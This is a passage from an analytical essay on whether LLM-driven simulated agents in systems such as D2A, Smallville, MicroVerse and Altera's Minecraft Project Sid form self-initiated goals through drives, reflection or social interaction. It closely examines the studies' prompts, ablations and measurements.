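The researchers compared D2A with three other designs, all using the model Llama 3.1 70B. ReAct reasons before each action, BabyAGI works through a prioritised task list, and LLMob derives motives and plans from the character's profile. None of the three was given Alice's desire scores. GPT-4o then read pairs of activity sequences and chose the more human-like one. It chose D2A over ReAct in 85% of comparisons, over LLMob in 72% and over BabyAGI in 66%. Its choices matched those of human judges in all 11 sample pairs on which the judges largely agreed.

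A sample morning suggests why ReAct did so badly. Alice prepares food in seven of eight 20-minute slots, usually another breakfast. The same fault led Klaus to eat three lunches in Smallville. D2A is partly protected against it because eating changes the hunger score, which makes another meal less attractive. The scores work partly as a short record of what Alice has already done.

But some of D2A's advantage could come from its prompt rather than its drives. The prompt that generates D2A's activities instructs the model to make them "reasonable and varied", while ReAct's prompt contains no request for variety.

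The second measure, dissatisfaction, adds up how far Alice's desires fall short of their targets:

dissatisfaction = Σ max(target − current score, 0)

Starting from random scores, D2A reduced dissatisfaction much more than the other three designs over eight steps. This test favours an agent that can see the scores over agents that can't. When every score started at 5, D2A's lead was not significant. Three people who planned a morning after reading only a description of the house did better than all four designs.

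Wang and colleagues also gave D2A a planner that scheduled the next few hours. The agent then satisfied its desires slightly less well, apparently because it kept to the plan when its needs changed. But staying with a project often means leaving some need unmet for a while. An agent that always attended to its greatest unmet need would stop composing whenever it became thirsty or lonely.

Mikeda and Goertzel object that D2A's desires are only text in a prompt, without persistent need deficits behind them. This objection is partly unfair, because the software does carry the desire scores from step to step. It applies better to the moment of decision, when the model reads a description and chooses. In Mikeda and Goertzel's own design, a separate component scores general actions, such as asking for clarification or staying silent, before the system writes any words.

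### From a need to a longer-term goal

Some later systems let needs influence what an agent aims for over days or weeks. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent*, simulated six food-delivery riders for 30 days. A rider's pleasure depends on changes in income, arousal on changes in stamina, and dominance on income rank. When the resulting emotion changes, the software chooses the rider's aim again from income, health and rank. A rider who has been chasing money can start looking after his health without being told to, but he can't adopt an aim outside those three.

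Yan and colleagues treat bodily and social needs differently. Hunger and fatigue build up by formula, while needs such as safety and belonging change with the model's assessment of what an event meant to the agent. Negative feedback from a group could thus lead an agent to seek out friends later. They report in their abstract that removing the motivation, planning or learning module raised errors in matching real behaviour by a factor of 1.5 to 3.2. In their introduction, they say that removing the motivation module made these errors up to ten times higher in one measure of movement.

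*CitySim* links needs to projects most directly. When the model revises an agent's long-term goals, its prompt includes the share of the day that the agent's needs were satisfied. The software also checks whether the agent has met fewer than three different people in the past week and whether its income is below 90% of its expenses. A lonely month could lead the model to give the agent a goal that no designer wrote, such as joining a choir.

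In that example, loneliness would explain why the agent adopted a new goal, but not why it chose a choir. The same low score could lead to a phone call, a party or a move to another city. The persona, the agent's memories and the model's knowledge of what lonely people do would have to determine which one it chose. The drive view is therefore more convincing about when an agent starts a project than about which project it chooses, and the question of self-initiated projects is mostly about that choice.

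None of the activities described in these experiments is clearly a project that started from a need. D2A's Alice drank water, meditated, had snacks and took a nap. At a party in a simulated park, where the researchers added desires for recognition, control and superiority, she joined a group discussion and helped paint a mural. These activities lasted one or two steps, and the mural was already part of the simulator's setting. The tests left little room for anything longer, and when people planned sample mornings in the same house, they didn't include any large projects either.

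It is also hard to identify a project that does not reduce to one of the listed needs, because "fun" and "social connection" are broad enough to cover almost anything. The model in *Humanoid Agents* classed 44% of activities as fun and 47% as social, while the human annotators classed 10% and 24% that way. After the fact, one could attribute Isabella's party to a need for company, Sam's candidacy to a need for recognition and Eddy's composition to a need for joy, although none of these characters had a meter for such needs.

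A fairer test would change the drives before the run. Researchers could give characters no stated aims, remove the need for company in half of the towns, and run every town for several weeks. If gatherings became rare only in the towns without that need, the need helped cause them. If characters there kept organising gatherings, the persona, the memories or the plots the model tends to produce would be a better explanation.

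There is some evidence against the claim that initiative requires drives. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents given memory and a feedback loop but no task organised their own activity, sometimes into systematic projects.

### Whether it matters who chose the drives

Designers of these systems choose the needs and how fast they decay. *Humanoid Agents* also specifies the kind of action that satisfies each need, and it sets the decay rates to suit the characters' usual activities so that the needs will have a noticeable influence. One might conclude that a drive is just another way for a designer to supply an aim.

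The natural reply is that animals don't choose their drives either. A person who starts a supper club out of loneliness has still started it, even though they didn't choose to feel lonely. This reply seems right, though limited. A programmer can give an agent a need for company without specifying a supper club as a way to meet it, so an agent that founded one when its score for company was low could meet the definition of a self-initiated project.

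It works less well for D2A, whose prompt includes the instruction "choose proper actions to satisfy your desires and values". A model trained to follow instructions may carry out this general instruction as it would any other task. An animal's hunger also does more than signal a need, since an animal that doesn't eat dies. In *Humanoid Agents*, a fullness of zero changes the words in the prompt.

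Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, tried to produce a drive without programming one in. The experiment simulated single-celled creatures and used no language model. Each creature was steered by a controller with at most twenty adjustable numbers. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When one expired, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller took over its body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to approach food.

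Over 100 lifetimes, the controllers became good at staying near food. In one version, their time there rose from 3% to between 68% and 86%. When Shkolnikov reversed the creatures' food sensors, populations that could still change learned to steer correctly again, while a frozen controller steered away from the food. In another version, selection produced a behavior Shkolnikov had not planned, a constant backward push that kept the body near food without using the sensors.

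Shkolnikov neither specified nor expected the backward push, but did decide that food would prolong a controller's life, and acknowledges that this acts as a criterion of fitness for the population. The experiment shows that a drive can arise through selection. Shkolnikov proposes connecting such a drive to a language-model character, but did not test whether this would give the character a project.

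Curiosity may be a better candidate than hunger for that purpose, because its object is less fixed. In older research on artificial curiosity, designers specified what the agent should learn to predict, usually the next state of its environment. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that this no longer works for language-model agents in open-ended settings such as scientific research, where an agent has to decide which questions are worth pursuing. A designer could build in a general drive to find things out, but the agent would still have to come up with the project.

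## Whether reflection creates new aims or restates old ones

The drive view does not explain how an agent comes up with a project. If memory can produce one, it should do so during reflection, when the model writes into the memory stream conclusions that the character has neither observed nor scheduled. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) counts Smallville among the open-ended environments that "allow agents to shape their own goals". Whether Smallville's characters did so depends largely on what their reflections contained.

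### From 100 records to five insights

The software adds up the importance scores of the events a character has recently perceived and starts a four-step reflection when the total passes 150. At an average score of 3, that takes about 50 events, so a dull day produces fewer reflections than an eventful one. Park and colleagues report two or three reflections per game day.

1. The software gives the model the character's 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three "most salient high-level questions" that those records can answer. For Klaus, the model's questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is.
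2. The software uses each question as a search query and retrieves relevant memories, which can include earlier reflections.
3. It gives the model these memories as a numbered list and prompts it for five high-level insights, each with the numbers of the statements that support it.
4. It stores the insights in the memory stream, with pointers to the records that the model cited.

Neither prompt contains a question about what the character wants or might try next. The first restricts the model to "only the information above", and the second is "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" The model's own question about Klaus's passion is close to a question about an aim, but the answer has to come from what he has already said and done.

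Some other designers' prompts do mention aims. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), the prompt for an agent's next move includes a "desire statement" with the agent's main goals for the turn, and the model has to explain how the planned actions advance them. *E2SIM* has a separate step in which the model can keep an existing goal, propose a new one or choose none, guided by a long-term aspiration that stays fixed for the whole run. Its designers found that a model prompted to generate goals did not reliably use past information to form good ones. Smallville's reflection prompts don't ask for aims at all, so it seems optimistic to expect new ones from them.

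### The Klaus Mueller tree

Reflections can cite earlier reflections, so they form a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly general statements above. Klaus's tree is the main published example.

| Level | Statement about Klaus | Change from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | He is reading a book on gentrification | – |
| Early reflection | He enjoys reading the book | An activity becomes an attitude |
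| Later reflection | He is dedicated to his research on gentrification | The attitude becomes a lasting trait |
| Top of the tree | He is highly dedicated to his research | The trait gets stronger and loses its topic |

Park and colleagues do not print Klaus's starting description. His paper on gentrification came from that description unless the model invented it on the first morning. If it came from the description, the top of the reflection tree contains less information about his project than the description did.

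The evidence for Klaus's dedication is also somewhat circular. His observations include his own actions, which followed a schedule that the model had written from his character summary. The summary made research a likely entry in the schedule, so he spent hours in the library, and the model then inferred from those hours that he was dedicated to research. That inference is less informative than it might be for a person, who could learn something about herself by noticing that she spends every evening on a paper.

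Generalising also removes the details that make an aim a project. The phrase "highly dedicated to his research" doesn't specify a subject or a next step. The planner has to add a place, a time and a task to turn it into a project.

Reflection can do more than restate old aims when it combines memories. Park and colleagues describe Klaus choosing one person to spend an hour with. With observations alone, he picked Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he met most often, although the two only saw each other in passing. With reflections, he picked Maria, because his reflections included the conclusion that both of them cared about research, in different fields. No single observation contained that conclusion, so reflection helped to form this preference.

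Klaus's answer may not have been stable. In the published interview, he answered a similar question by naming Ayesha Khan, a fellow student who is writing a thesis on Shakespeare's language. He also described several conversations with Wolfgang about his paper, which doesn't fit the account of Wolfgang as a neighbour he only passed in the corridor. The two accounts probably come from different runs or different moments in the same run.

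### Restating, strengthening and forming an aim

Reflection could affect an aim in three ways, and each would leave different traces in the memory stream.

| Effect of reflection | What the memory stream would show |
|---|---|
| Restates an aim | The aim is already in the character's description or plans, and the character's actions do not change |
| Strengthens an aim | The aim is already there, but the software retrieves it more often and it takes up more of the character's time |
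| Forms a new aim | The aim first appears in a reflection, and the memories cited for it contain only the ingredients |

Klaus's tree clearly restates an aim and may also strengthen it. A reflection about his dedication can enter his character summary, as a sentence from a written description can, and the summary appears in most of his prompts. If the software runs the five-insight prompt once for each question, each round of reflection can add up to 15 insights, or 30 to 45 a day. Several insights about research could then be candidates for the same retrieval. Park and colleagues do not report how Klaus's hours of research changed over the two days, so the published results don't show whether reflection strengthened his aim.

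*CityReal* (2026), a simulation of city life, strengthens existing reflections. At the end of each day, the model proposes up to four reflections on an agent's behavioural tendencies, each with evidence and an implication for future behaviour. If a proposal agrees with an existing reflection, the software merges the two and adds the new evidence. It does not store a proposal with little evidence as a separate entry. This rule sensibly guards against jumping to conclusions, but it would also tend to filter out new aims, which usually have little past behaviour to support them.

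### Maria's gift for Wolfgang

In Park and colleagues' best example of reflection in use, an interviewer asked Maria what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without access to her reflections, she said she didn't know what he liked, despite their many interactions. With access, she suggested books or software related to mathematical music composition, because he was interested in it.

The interviewer gave Maria the aim of getting Wolfgang a present. Reflection provided a fact about Wolfgang that let her make this vague aim specific, but it neither restated an aim of hers nor formed a new one. The gift question was one of the 25 standard interview questions, and there is no report that Maria bought anything or had planned to. When Klaus answered the same question about Ayesha, he suggested something that reflected their shared interests, "like a book".

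Still, the example shows how reflection could shape an existing project. If Maria had already intended to do something for Wolfgang's birthday, knowing about his interest in music would have affected what she did. The interview ratings support this more modest role, since answers became less believable without reflection.

### Isabella's interest in literature

Isabella's case is closer to a new aim. Other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a networking event for her party. Park and colleagues write that these ideas did not fit her interests and character, but that other characters' interests shaped hers over time. When someone asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it and had also been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community.

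Literature was not among Isabella's original interests, so her later interest in it was not a restatement. Reflection could have strengthened this interest. After repeated conversations about a Shakespeare reading, the model might have concluded that Isabella was interested in literature, and a later search could have returned that conclusion as one of her characteristics. But Park and colleagues do not show such a reflection, and the model could have produced her answer about literature from the conversations alone.

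The question was also leading. For the party, the researchers checked each "yes" against the character's memory stream, but they report no similar check of Isabella's taste in books. They also do not report that she read a play or held the reading. She acquired a professed interest, and it is uncertain whether she would have acted on it.

Park and colleagues suspect that Isabella's agreeableness came from instruction tuning. *ID-RAG* (2025), which proposes storing a character's identity separately from its experiences, offers another explanation, that a character's core traits become diluted as its memory grows, making it overly impressionable. If instruction tuning was responsible, Isabella should have been just as agreeable on the first morning, whereas dilution should have led her to accept unsuitable ideas only as her memory filled up. Counting her refusals by time of day would help distinguish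 the two explanations.

Isabella's interest in Shakespeare may well have come from Ayesha, whose thesis was probably part of her own character description. If so, a person wrote the interest into Ayesha's character, and Isabella picked it up in conversation. The interest would still be Isabella's, just as a hobby people take up from a friend is still theirs. But it would be new only to her, not to Smallville, and she would have acquired it rather than initiated it herself.

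An aim that combines borrowed ideas has a better claim to being new than one that repeats a single idea. If one description mentions Shakespeare and another mentions a Valentine's Day party, neither mentions a Shakespeare reading at the party, so the character who first suggested it added a little.

It also matters whether Isabella was selective. If she would have accepted almost any suggestion, her interest in literature reflects which characters she happened to meet and how agreeable the model was. We would have more reason to call the interest hers if she had turned down the networking event and taken up the reading because it suited her idea of a welcoming café.

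### Recording what reflection changes

*MicroVerse* records changes to characters' identities more systematically. It places 25 characters, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where they die if they run out of water. During reflection, the model may revise a character's profile, which covers values, moral boundaries, personality and goals.

Across nine runs, characters added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception. For example, Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The reflection prompt doesn't mention self-deception, so the model did not copy the theme from it. But the prompt shows the model the character's original and current profiles and has it decide whether the character has changed, which may encourage such confessions. The model's training as a helpful assistant may also encourage them. The researchers have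 not yet run a version without personas, which would help separate these explanations.

Hale, a water trader whose original goal was to control the price of water, came closest to gaining a new aim. In one run, the model revised his profile five times, adding the commitment "I must acknowledge when I fail these boundaries, and track the pattern". A character could track his own failures over many days, and Hale's starting profile does not mention doing so. But the study does not show that he did it. He completed no trades in that run, and in six of the nine runs he died before he could reflect.

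Such revisions were rare in a second experiment, which varied the total importance needed to trigger a reflection. In runs of 40 time steps, five of the 25 characters revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150, the threshold used in Smallville. The analysis counted changes to moral boundaries and did not track goals separately, so it is only indirect evidence about aims.

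In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), agents start out identical and use reflection to edit the numbers that determine how strongly each one stays in its current behavioural state. The agents spent 94% of their time in one state, but after a shock to that state, the share fell to 6%. Agents whose reflections could not edit the numbers were unable to leave it. In a group of five, the agents with editing also developed distinct levels of cooperation and risk-taking, while those without it stayed alike. Reflection changed what these agents did, but only within the kinds of behaviour that the designers had defined.

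### Removing or altering reflections

Park and colleagues removed reflections only for interviews. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) removed them during the activity, a donation game in which agents decide whether to help others at a cost to themselves and can gossip about how others behaved. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode and OpenAI's o4-mini still cooperated nearly 100% of the time. Four other models stayed above 90%, but Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct stopped cooperating altogether. Reflection kept the weaker models cooperating, while stronger ones needed only the current situation and the message history. Because the game had already set the choice between helping and not helping, the result concerns how agents keep to a course of action, not how they find a new one.

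In *CitySim*, agents form beliefs from experience about places such as a café or a park, and these beliefs resemble reflections. Removing them made the agents' activities and reactions to events markedly less human-like, and their plans less adaptive. The ratings are not enough to tell whether any aims disappeared.

A stored conclusion may also have no effect. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examined agents that learn from earlier tasks, using both detailed records of past attempts and condensed lessons drawn from them. Altering the records significantly reduced performance, but altering the lessons often made almost no difference, even though they were in the prompt. These agents were solving tasks rather than living in a simulated town, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that a character's reflections show what drives it.

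However, memories that the model writes for itself can strongly affect an agent's behaviour. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, 50 agents without assigned goals decided what to record about their experiences. The study swapped personas or memories in 20 pairs of agents, far more than the single pair described earlier. Either swap moved an agent's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, with memory having slightly more effect. The memories may have carried some of the original persona, because a model playing that persona had chosen what to write down. They also mixed events with conclusions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of reflection.

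### What would settle the question

Convincing evidence that reflection creates new aims would be an aim that first appears in a reflection, is absent from everything people supplied, and later changes what the character does. None of the Smallville reflections that Park and colleagues print contains an aim that first appears there.

Suppose the model concluded during a reflection that Klaus wanted to hold an advice evening for tenants, and the next day he asked Isabella if he could use the café. Researchers would first have to search all 25 character descriptions, the starting memories, the prompts and any user commands for the idea. Searching only Klaus's description would not be enough, because he could have picked up the idea from a neighbour.

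They could then copy the town as it was just after the reflection and, in one copy, delete the new conclusion but keep the observations it was based on. If Klaus organised the evening only in the copy that kept the conclusion, the reflection mattered. The observations were enough if he organised it in both. They would need several pairs of copies because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, even a subtle change in how the software weights memories can alter how a character acts, plans and reflects.

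Smallville's pointers would help identify which observations to keep, but they are only a guide. The model generated the citations along with the conclusion, so the records it cited may not be the ones that influenced that conclusion.

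## Whether Minecraft agents chose their own roles

Park and colleagues printed only a few of the reflections that might have given Smallville's characters new aims. Altera, the company that ran agents in Minecraft, published the prompt that generated its agents' aims and several of the descriptions used in it, so readers can trace those aims much more directly.

Altera's researchers report in *Project Sid* (2024) that their agents became farmers, miners and guards on their own. The researchers set three conditions for this claim: agents should choose and change their roles themselves, the roles should arise from interaction and experience "without explicit direction or constraints", and agents should act according to those roles. *Emergence World* (2026), which introduces a newer platform for simulated societies, repeats the claim, listing "spontaneous role specialization" among Project Sid's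 results.

### Ten modules and one controller

In Minecraft, players gather materials from a landscape of blocks and craft them into tools, food and buildings. Each Altera agent runs on about ten software modules, including ones for memory, speech, generating goals and judging what other agents feel and intend. The modules run in parallel, so an agent can flee from a monster while a slower module is still planning.

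Parallel modules can also contradict each other. In Altera's example, one agent asks another for a pickaxe, and the second agent's speech module produces the reply "Sure thing!" while its action module sends it off exploring. To prevent this, a module called the cognitive controller makes the high-level decisions and passes them to the other modules. It receives only some of the available information, and the designers control which. They can make an agent more sociable, for instance, by ensuring that the controller always receives social information.

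Altera started with single agents and small groups. In one experiment, a chef with limited food to hand out to four hungry characters favoured those who seemed to value him most. The designers gave the chef his job, but he chose whom to feed based on what he had concluded about each character. In the experiment on roles, too, the designers supplied some elements and the agents acquired others.

### Thirty agents with the same description

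Altera placed 30 agents in one village for 20 minutes, a full day of game time, and ran each version of the experiment three times. All the agents had the same two traits and remembered the same places. The designers also gave them all the same community goal, which in the basic version was to survive with the other players and create an efficient village.

Every 5 to 10 seconds, the software prompted the model to keep or replace each agent's current subgoal, such as getting oak planks for a shelter. The agent could then use the subgoal when deciding what to do next. After the run, another model, GPT-4o, inferred a role from each set of five consecutive subgoals. A label such as "farmer" is therefore based on an agent's stated aims over roughly 25 to 50 seconds.

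The agents divided into roles such as farmer, miner, engineer, guard, explorer and blacksmith, and mostly kept them. When Altera removed the social module, which let agents form profiles of one another, the roles became much more alike and did not last.

To compare the groups, Altera measured the entropy of the roles. If pᵢ is the share of agents in role i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Thirty farmers would have an entropy of 0, and six roles with five agents each would have an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79.

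The measure depends on how GPT-4o distinguishes between roles. It labelled one agent in the published examples an engineer because the agent was working on advanced farming techniques, and Altera acknowledges that "farmer" would have been just as correct. If the five engineers in the invented village above were labelled farmers, the entropy would fall from 1.79 to 1.56. But GPT-4o also labelled the agents without the social module, so a tendency to exaggerate differences between roles cannot easily explain why those agents looked so much more alike.

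The agents' actions also matched their roles. Artists mostly picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, and fishers made fishing rods and boats. Since GPT-4o had inferred the roles from the subgoals, this match shows that agents acted on their subgoals.

### Where the jobs came from

The prompt that produced the subgoals begins with the agent's name and the community goal. It continues with the instruction "You need to find one subgoal aligned with your goal", the agent's traits, a summary of what other agents are doing, and the agent's current subgoal. It ends with a question about whether the agent wants to change its subgoal and an instruction to keep the current one unless the agent has none or has already accomplished it.

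| Feature of the roles | Main source |
|---|---|
| They serve the village | The community goal |
| They suit the surroundings | The remembered places and the model's knowledge of Minecraft |
| They differ between agents | Summaries of what others are doing, and chance |
| They last | Partly the instruction to keep the current subgoal |
| A particular agent has a particular role | Nobody assigned it |

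Altera's own comparison shows how much the agents' roles depended on the community goal. In two further versions, the researchers changed only that goal and kept the agents' traits and remembered places the same. When the goal was a military society with strong defences, some agents became scouts and strategists. When it was an artistic village with a thriving culture, some became curators and collectors. Neither pair of roles appeared in the other kind of village. The designers never wrote the word "curator", but it is an obvious role in a village devoted to art.

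The places the agents remembered suggested more of the jobs. The published description of one agent, Loyd, includes coordinates, so readers can calculate how far each place was from his starting point.

| Place in Loyd's memory | Distance from his start, in blocks | Work it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Village square, market and town hall | 13 | Trade or administration |
| Farmable land | 41 | Growing crops |
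| Forest of oak trees | 90 | Gathering wood |
| Cave with coal, iron and diamonds | 112 | Mining |
| Pasture with sheep and pigs | 251 | Raising animals |

An agent that has to help a village survive and knows of good land nearby doesn't need much initiative to take up farming. The table lists no such place for guards or blacksmiths, so those roles probably came from the model's general knowledge. Minecraft's computer-controlled villagers include farmers, fishermen and several kinds of smith, so text about the game would have exposed the model to these jobs.

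The prompt also rules out one profession: "You CANNOT BUILD. Do NOT choose to be a builder." The ban was sensible, since Altera's agents had no vision and poor spatial reasoning, which made them bad at building. But it violates Altera's second condition, that there be no explicit constraints on the choice of role. Builders still appear in the analysis of actions, crafting fences. Either some agents ignored the ban, or GPT-4o labeled agents as builders when they were doing something else.

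### How identical agents came to differ

The agents had the same traits, places and goal, but their names and exact situations differed, and a language model's output varies from one request to another. These small differences could grow once each agent's prompt included a summary of what the others were doing.

Suppose the model chooses farming 80% of the time (an invented figure) when given only the goal and the remembered places. Thirty agents with no information about each other would then include about 24 farmers. But if an agent's prompt states that several others are already growing food, then mining or standing guard becomes a more sensible way to help. This would explain why roles became uniform when Altera removed the social module.

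The agents' two shared traits probably helped them divide the labour. All of them were "independent" and preferred to work alone, and all were expressive and let others know what they were doing. Agents that announce their work and avoid joining in with anyone else's are likely to end up doing different jobs. Altera didn't report a version with neutral or more sociable traits, so it is unclear how much the roles depended on these two.

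The prompt doesn't instruct agents to do something different from their neighbours. The model had to infer that a village with enough farmers could use a guard. The run therefore contributed to the choice of roles, and that contribution depended on interaction, as the memory view predicts.

Stable division of labour also appears outside Minecraft. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, even agents with identical skills settled into fixed jobs without central coordination, scoring 0.972 on a measure of how firmly the division was established. Agents with complementary skills specialised faster and scored 0.985.

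### Why the roles lasted

During a 20-minute run, the software prompted the model for each agent's subgoal between 120 and 240 times. Even a slight tendency to switch would have made most agents change roles at least once. An agent with a 5% chance of changing roles at each of 120 independent prompts would have only a 0.2% chance of keeping one role throughout (0.95¹²⁰). With a 1% chance of changing at each prompt, it would have a 30% chance of keeping one role.

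The instruction to keep the current subgoal reduces that chance. In the published examples, the engineer's five subgoals are the same sentence, word for word. Many subgoals also have no natural end, so an agent told to keep its aim until it is accomplished could work on "a stable food supply for the village" for as long as the simulation runs.

However, the agents without the social module also generated subgoals, presumably from a similar prompt, and their roles did not last. If their prompt contained the same instruction, the instruction was not enough by itself to produce lasting roles. Their subgoals may have been small tasks that they soon finished, or information about what others were doing may have led the model to keep each agent in one job. Altera could have tested the instruction by deleting it from the prompt and leaving the social module in place.

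Groups that get a new task each time behave very differently. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents organised themselves without assigned roles and invented new ones for each task. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names across the experiments, and groups of 64 used about as many. More than half the names in the larger groups appeared only once. These agents were solving tasks rather than living in a village, but they show that models can divide up work without settling into professions.

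### What the agents did choose

Many multi-agent systems give their agents much less choice of role. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) contrasts experiments on spontaneous roles with systems such as MetaGPT, whose designers assign software-engineering jobs in the prompts. Altera didn't assign its agents jobs this way. Loyd's description makes him no more suited to farming than to mining, so if he became a farmer, it was because of something that happened during the run.

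The agents chose their own roles in a project that somebody else had given them, much as a work crew ordered to set up a camp might decide among themselves who fetches the water. A role may be self-initiated in the narrow sense that no instruction mentions it, but the agents did not initiate the larger aim it serves.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its review of earlier simulations. It accepts that agents with identical starting points can spontaneously take on different roles, but treats this as weaker than having individual objectives. Agents with different jobs can still share a single objective, as Altera's did.

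### A tax vote with hired persuaders

Altera's second main experiment was about laws. Twenty-five agents lived under a written constitution that required them to put 20% of their inventory into a community chest during regular tax seasons. Three "influencers" and an election manager joined them. The influencers campaigned either for or against taxation, and the election manager turned the agents' comments into amendments and held a vote. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and any change to the constitution took effect halfway through.

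Before the tax law changed, agents paid about 20%, as the law required. In one run with anti-tax influencers, a vote lowered the rate to between 5 and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments went up. Altera ran each condition four times.

In the anti-tax run, the citizens voted for a new tax rate that a designer had written into a persona. The published description of Thorin, one of the anti-tax influencers, says that 20% is far too high and that the rate should be around 5 to 10%. The software also prompted every citizen to comment on the constitution and included the question "What should change?", so they didn't have to come up with the idea of reform either.

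The experiment is better evidence that agents can influence one another and then follow a new rule. When Altera froze the constitution, campaigning alone did not change what agents paid. The agents seem to have responded to the written law, and the influencers affected payments by getting it changed.

In several runs, a guard stayed by the community chests between tax seasons while the others were away gathering resources. This behavior was less closely scripted. The agents' descriptions included occupations, so the job of guard was probably supplied, but the account of the experiment mentions no order to protect the chests. The guard's choice resembles Alice's coding project in Jeong's simulation.

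### Twenty priests and a list of memes

Altera ran 500 agents for two and a half hours in its experiment on culture. About 200 started in six towns and the rest in the countryside. Twenty agents in Meadowbrook, one of the towns, were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their descriptions were specific about spreading the religion. A priest called Norman, for example, is described as passionate about converting others, someone who "cannot help" inviting them to join and has a talent for relating the faith to whatever interests them.

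Altera openly said that it introduced this religion in a controlled way, as a fixed doctrine whose spread it wanted to track. The priests' project is therefore a seeded intention. The run could show whether that intention would pass to agents who had started without it.

The study counted any agent who said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any agent who said "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect convert. Both groups grew throughout the run and were still growing after two hours. But an agent who said it didn't want to become a Pastafarian would count as a convert. The analysis also let agents move up the scale of conversion but never down, so the total number of converts could not fall. The result shows that talk about the religion spread from town to town, but it is much weaker evidence that any agent adopted the religion as an aim.

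The other ideas in the same run are more relevant to whether agents start their own projects. Altera used a language model to summarise the agents' goals and picked out recurring themes, which it called memes. These included dance parties, talent shows, meditation circles, vintage fashion, community gardens and pranks. Agents in Woodhaven often talked about the environment, while those in Clearwater preferred pranks. A language model randomly generated the personalities of all the agents except the priests, and the two sample descriptions from this run contain no community goal.

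A dance party that no persona or goal mentioned would be a stronger example than Isabella's party or a farmer's job. Altera published only one description of an ordinary agent, a laid-back character called Nona who avoids work. The other generated personalities covered a wide range of social types and may well have included dancers and pranksters. Altera also doesn't report whether any agents held a dance party, because it looked for themes in what agents intended and said.

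Other explanations also fit the themes. Every agent's memory placed Woodhaven in a forest, which may have encouraged the talk about trees and conservation. The list also included pasta-themed gatherings, which clearly came from the priests. Language models often produce community festivals and gardens when writing about small towns, as Rettberg and Wigers found in their 11,800 stories. The summarising model also listed "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome" as part of the agents' culture, although it was an error in which agents relied too heavily on a single resource.

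### The thousand-agent civilisation

Project Sid became famous for its size. Altera's announcement, *What is Project Sid?*, described simulating "tens, hundred, and even thousands of agents together". Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* described a world of 1,000 agents "left to their own devices", in which the agents adopted gems as a currency and corrupt priests bribed people. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, an interview with Altera's founder Robert Yang, introduced the project as 1,000 agents set free in Minecraft while their creators checked on them occasionally.

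Altera ran more than 1,000 agents at once, but this overloaded the Minecraft server, and some agents stopped responding at times. *Project Sid* therefore bases its whole analysis of culture and religion on one run of 500 agents. A single run cannot show whether Woodhaven would become environmentally minded again. Altera repeated the experiments on roles and taxes, so their results are better supported, but each experiment used about 30 agents. The technical report does not analyse a gem currency or bribery.

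The agents also had more help keeping their society going than the phrase "left to their own devices" suggests. According to BBC Science Focus's *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, groups of agents got stuck in endless polite agreement or chased goals they could not reach. Yang told the magazine that the team had to introduce things into the society to counter this and "make sure it wouldn't collapse".

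In their section on limitations, Altera's researchers write that the agents can operate within existing social structures but lack "robust innate drives", such as survival, curiosity and community. They add that the agents cannot show how institutions like democracy or money would arise from nothing, because the underlying models were trained on human knowledge that already includes them.

That admission rules out reading the tax vote as the invention of democracy, and Altera had supplied the constitution and the voting system in any case. It is a weaker objection to the claim about roles, because people can decide for themselves to become farmers without having invented farming.

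### Fifty agents and a ration book

Later groups of Minecraft agents have run on much stronger models with shorter instructions. *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment by YC Labs, the research group of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Olam Labs, which builds environments for groups of agents. They placed 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in a Minecraft world for three hours and gave them the goal "Build a thriving civilization." The agents could send each other direct messages, look one another up in a directory and share files.

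An agent called Ada became the leader because her name came first in the directory. Other agents asked for her approval, and she wrote a plan for the colony. The designers had to list the names in some order, and the agents treated that order as a ranking. The role came from neither a persona nor a negotiation. Researchers can easily miss a source like this when they look only at the goal and the character descriptions.

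Twenty-two of the run's 34 deaths happened during the first night. The agents then gave up many of their ambitious projects and concentrated on food and shelter, although agents that died reappeared, losing only their belongings. They set up a ration ledger, written rules and permits. Ada's plans named Tamsin as the coordinator of food priorities, and Ines kept the ration list and approved requests, even for a single cooked cod. The agents sent about 5,900 messages over the three hours. *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that four agents spent 11 minutes discussing who should be the only one to fertilise a wheat field.

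The goal, "Build a thriving civilization," was even less specific than Altera's community goals, and the agents created offices and procedures that nobody had assigned. The ration system can reasonably be called their own project, though it also helped keep the colony alive, and any model would know about rationing from accounts of wars and sieges. As in Project Sid, the agents only had to decide that they needed an institution they already knew about.

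The model probably shaped that institution. In a separate contest between teams of 50 agents in Mindustry, a factory-building game, the researchers saw the GPT agents split work into small tasks and message each other constantly. Claude agents behaved more as if a single leader were guiding them, and reached agreement more democratically, according to 凤凰网. The way a team divides its work can therefore reflect habits from training, even when the agents settle the details themselves.

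### Four agents and a dragon

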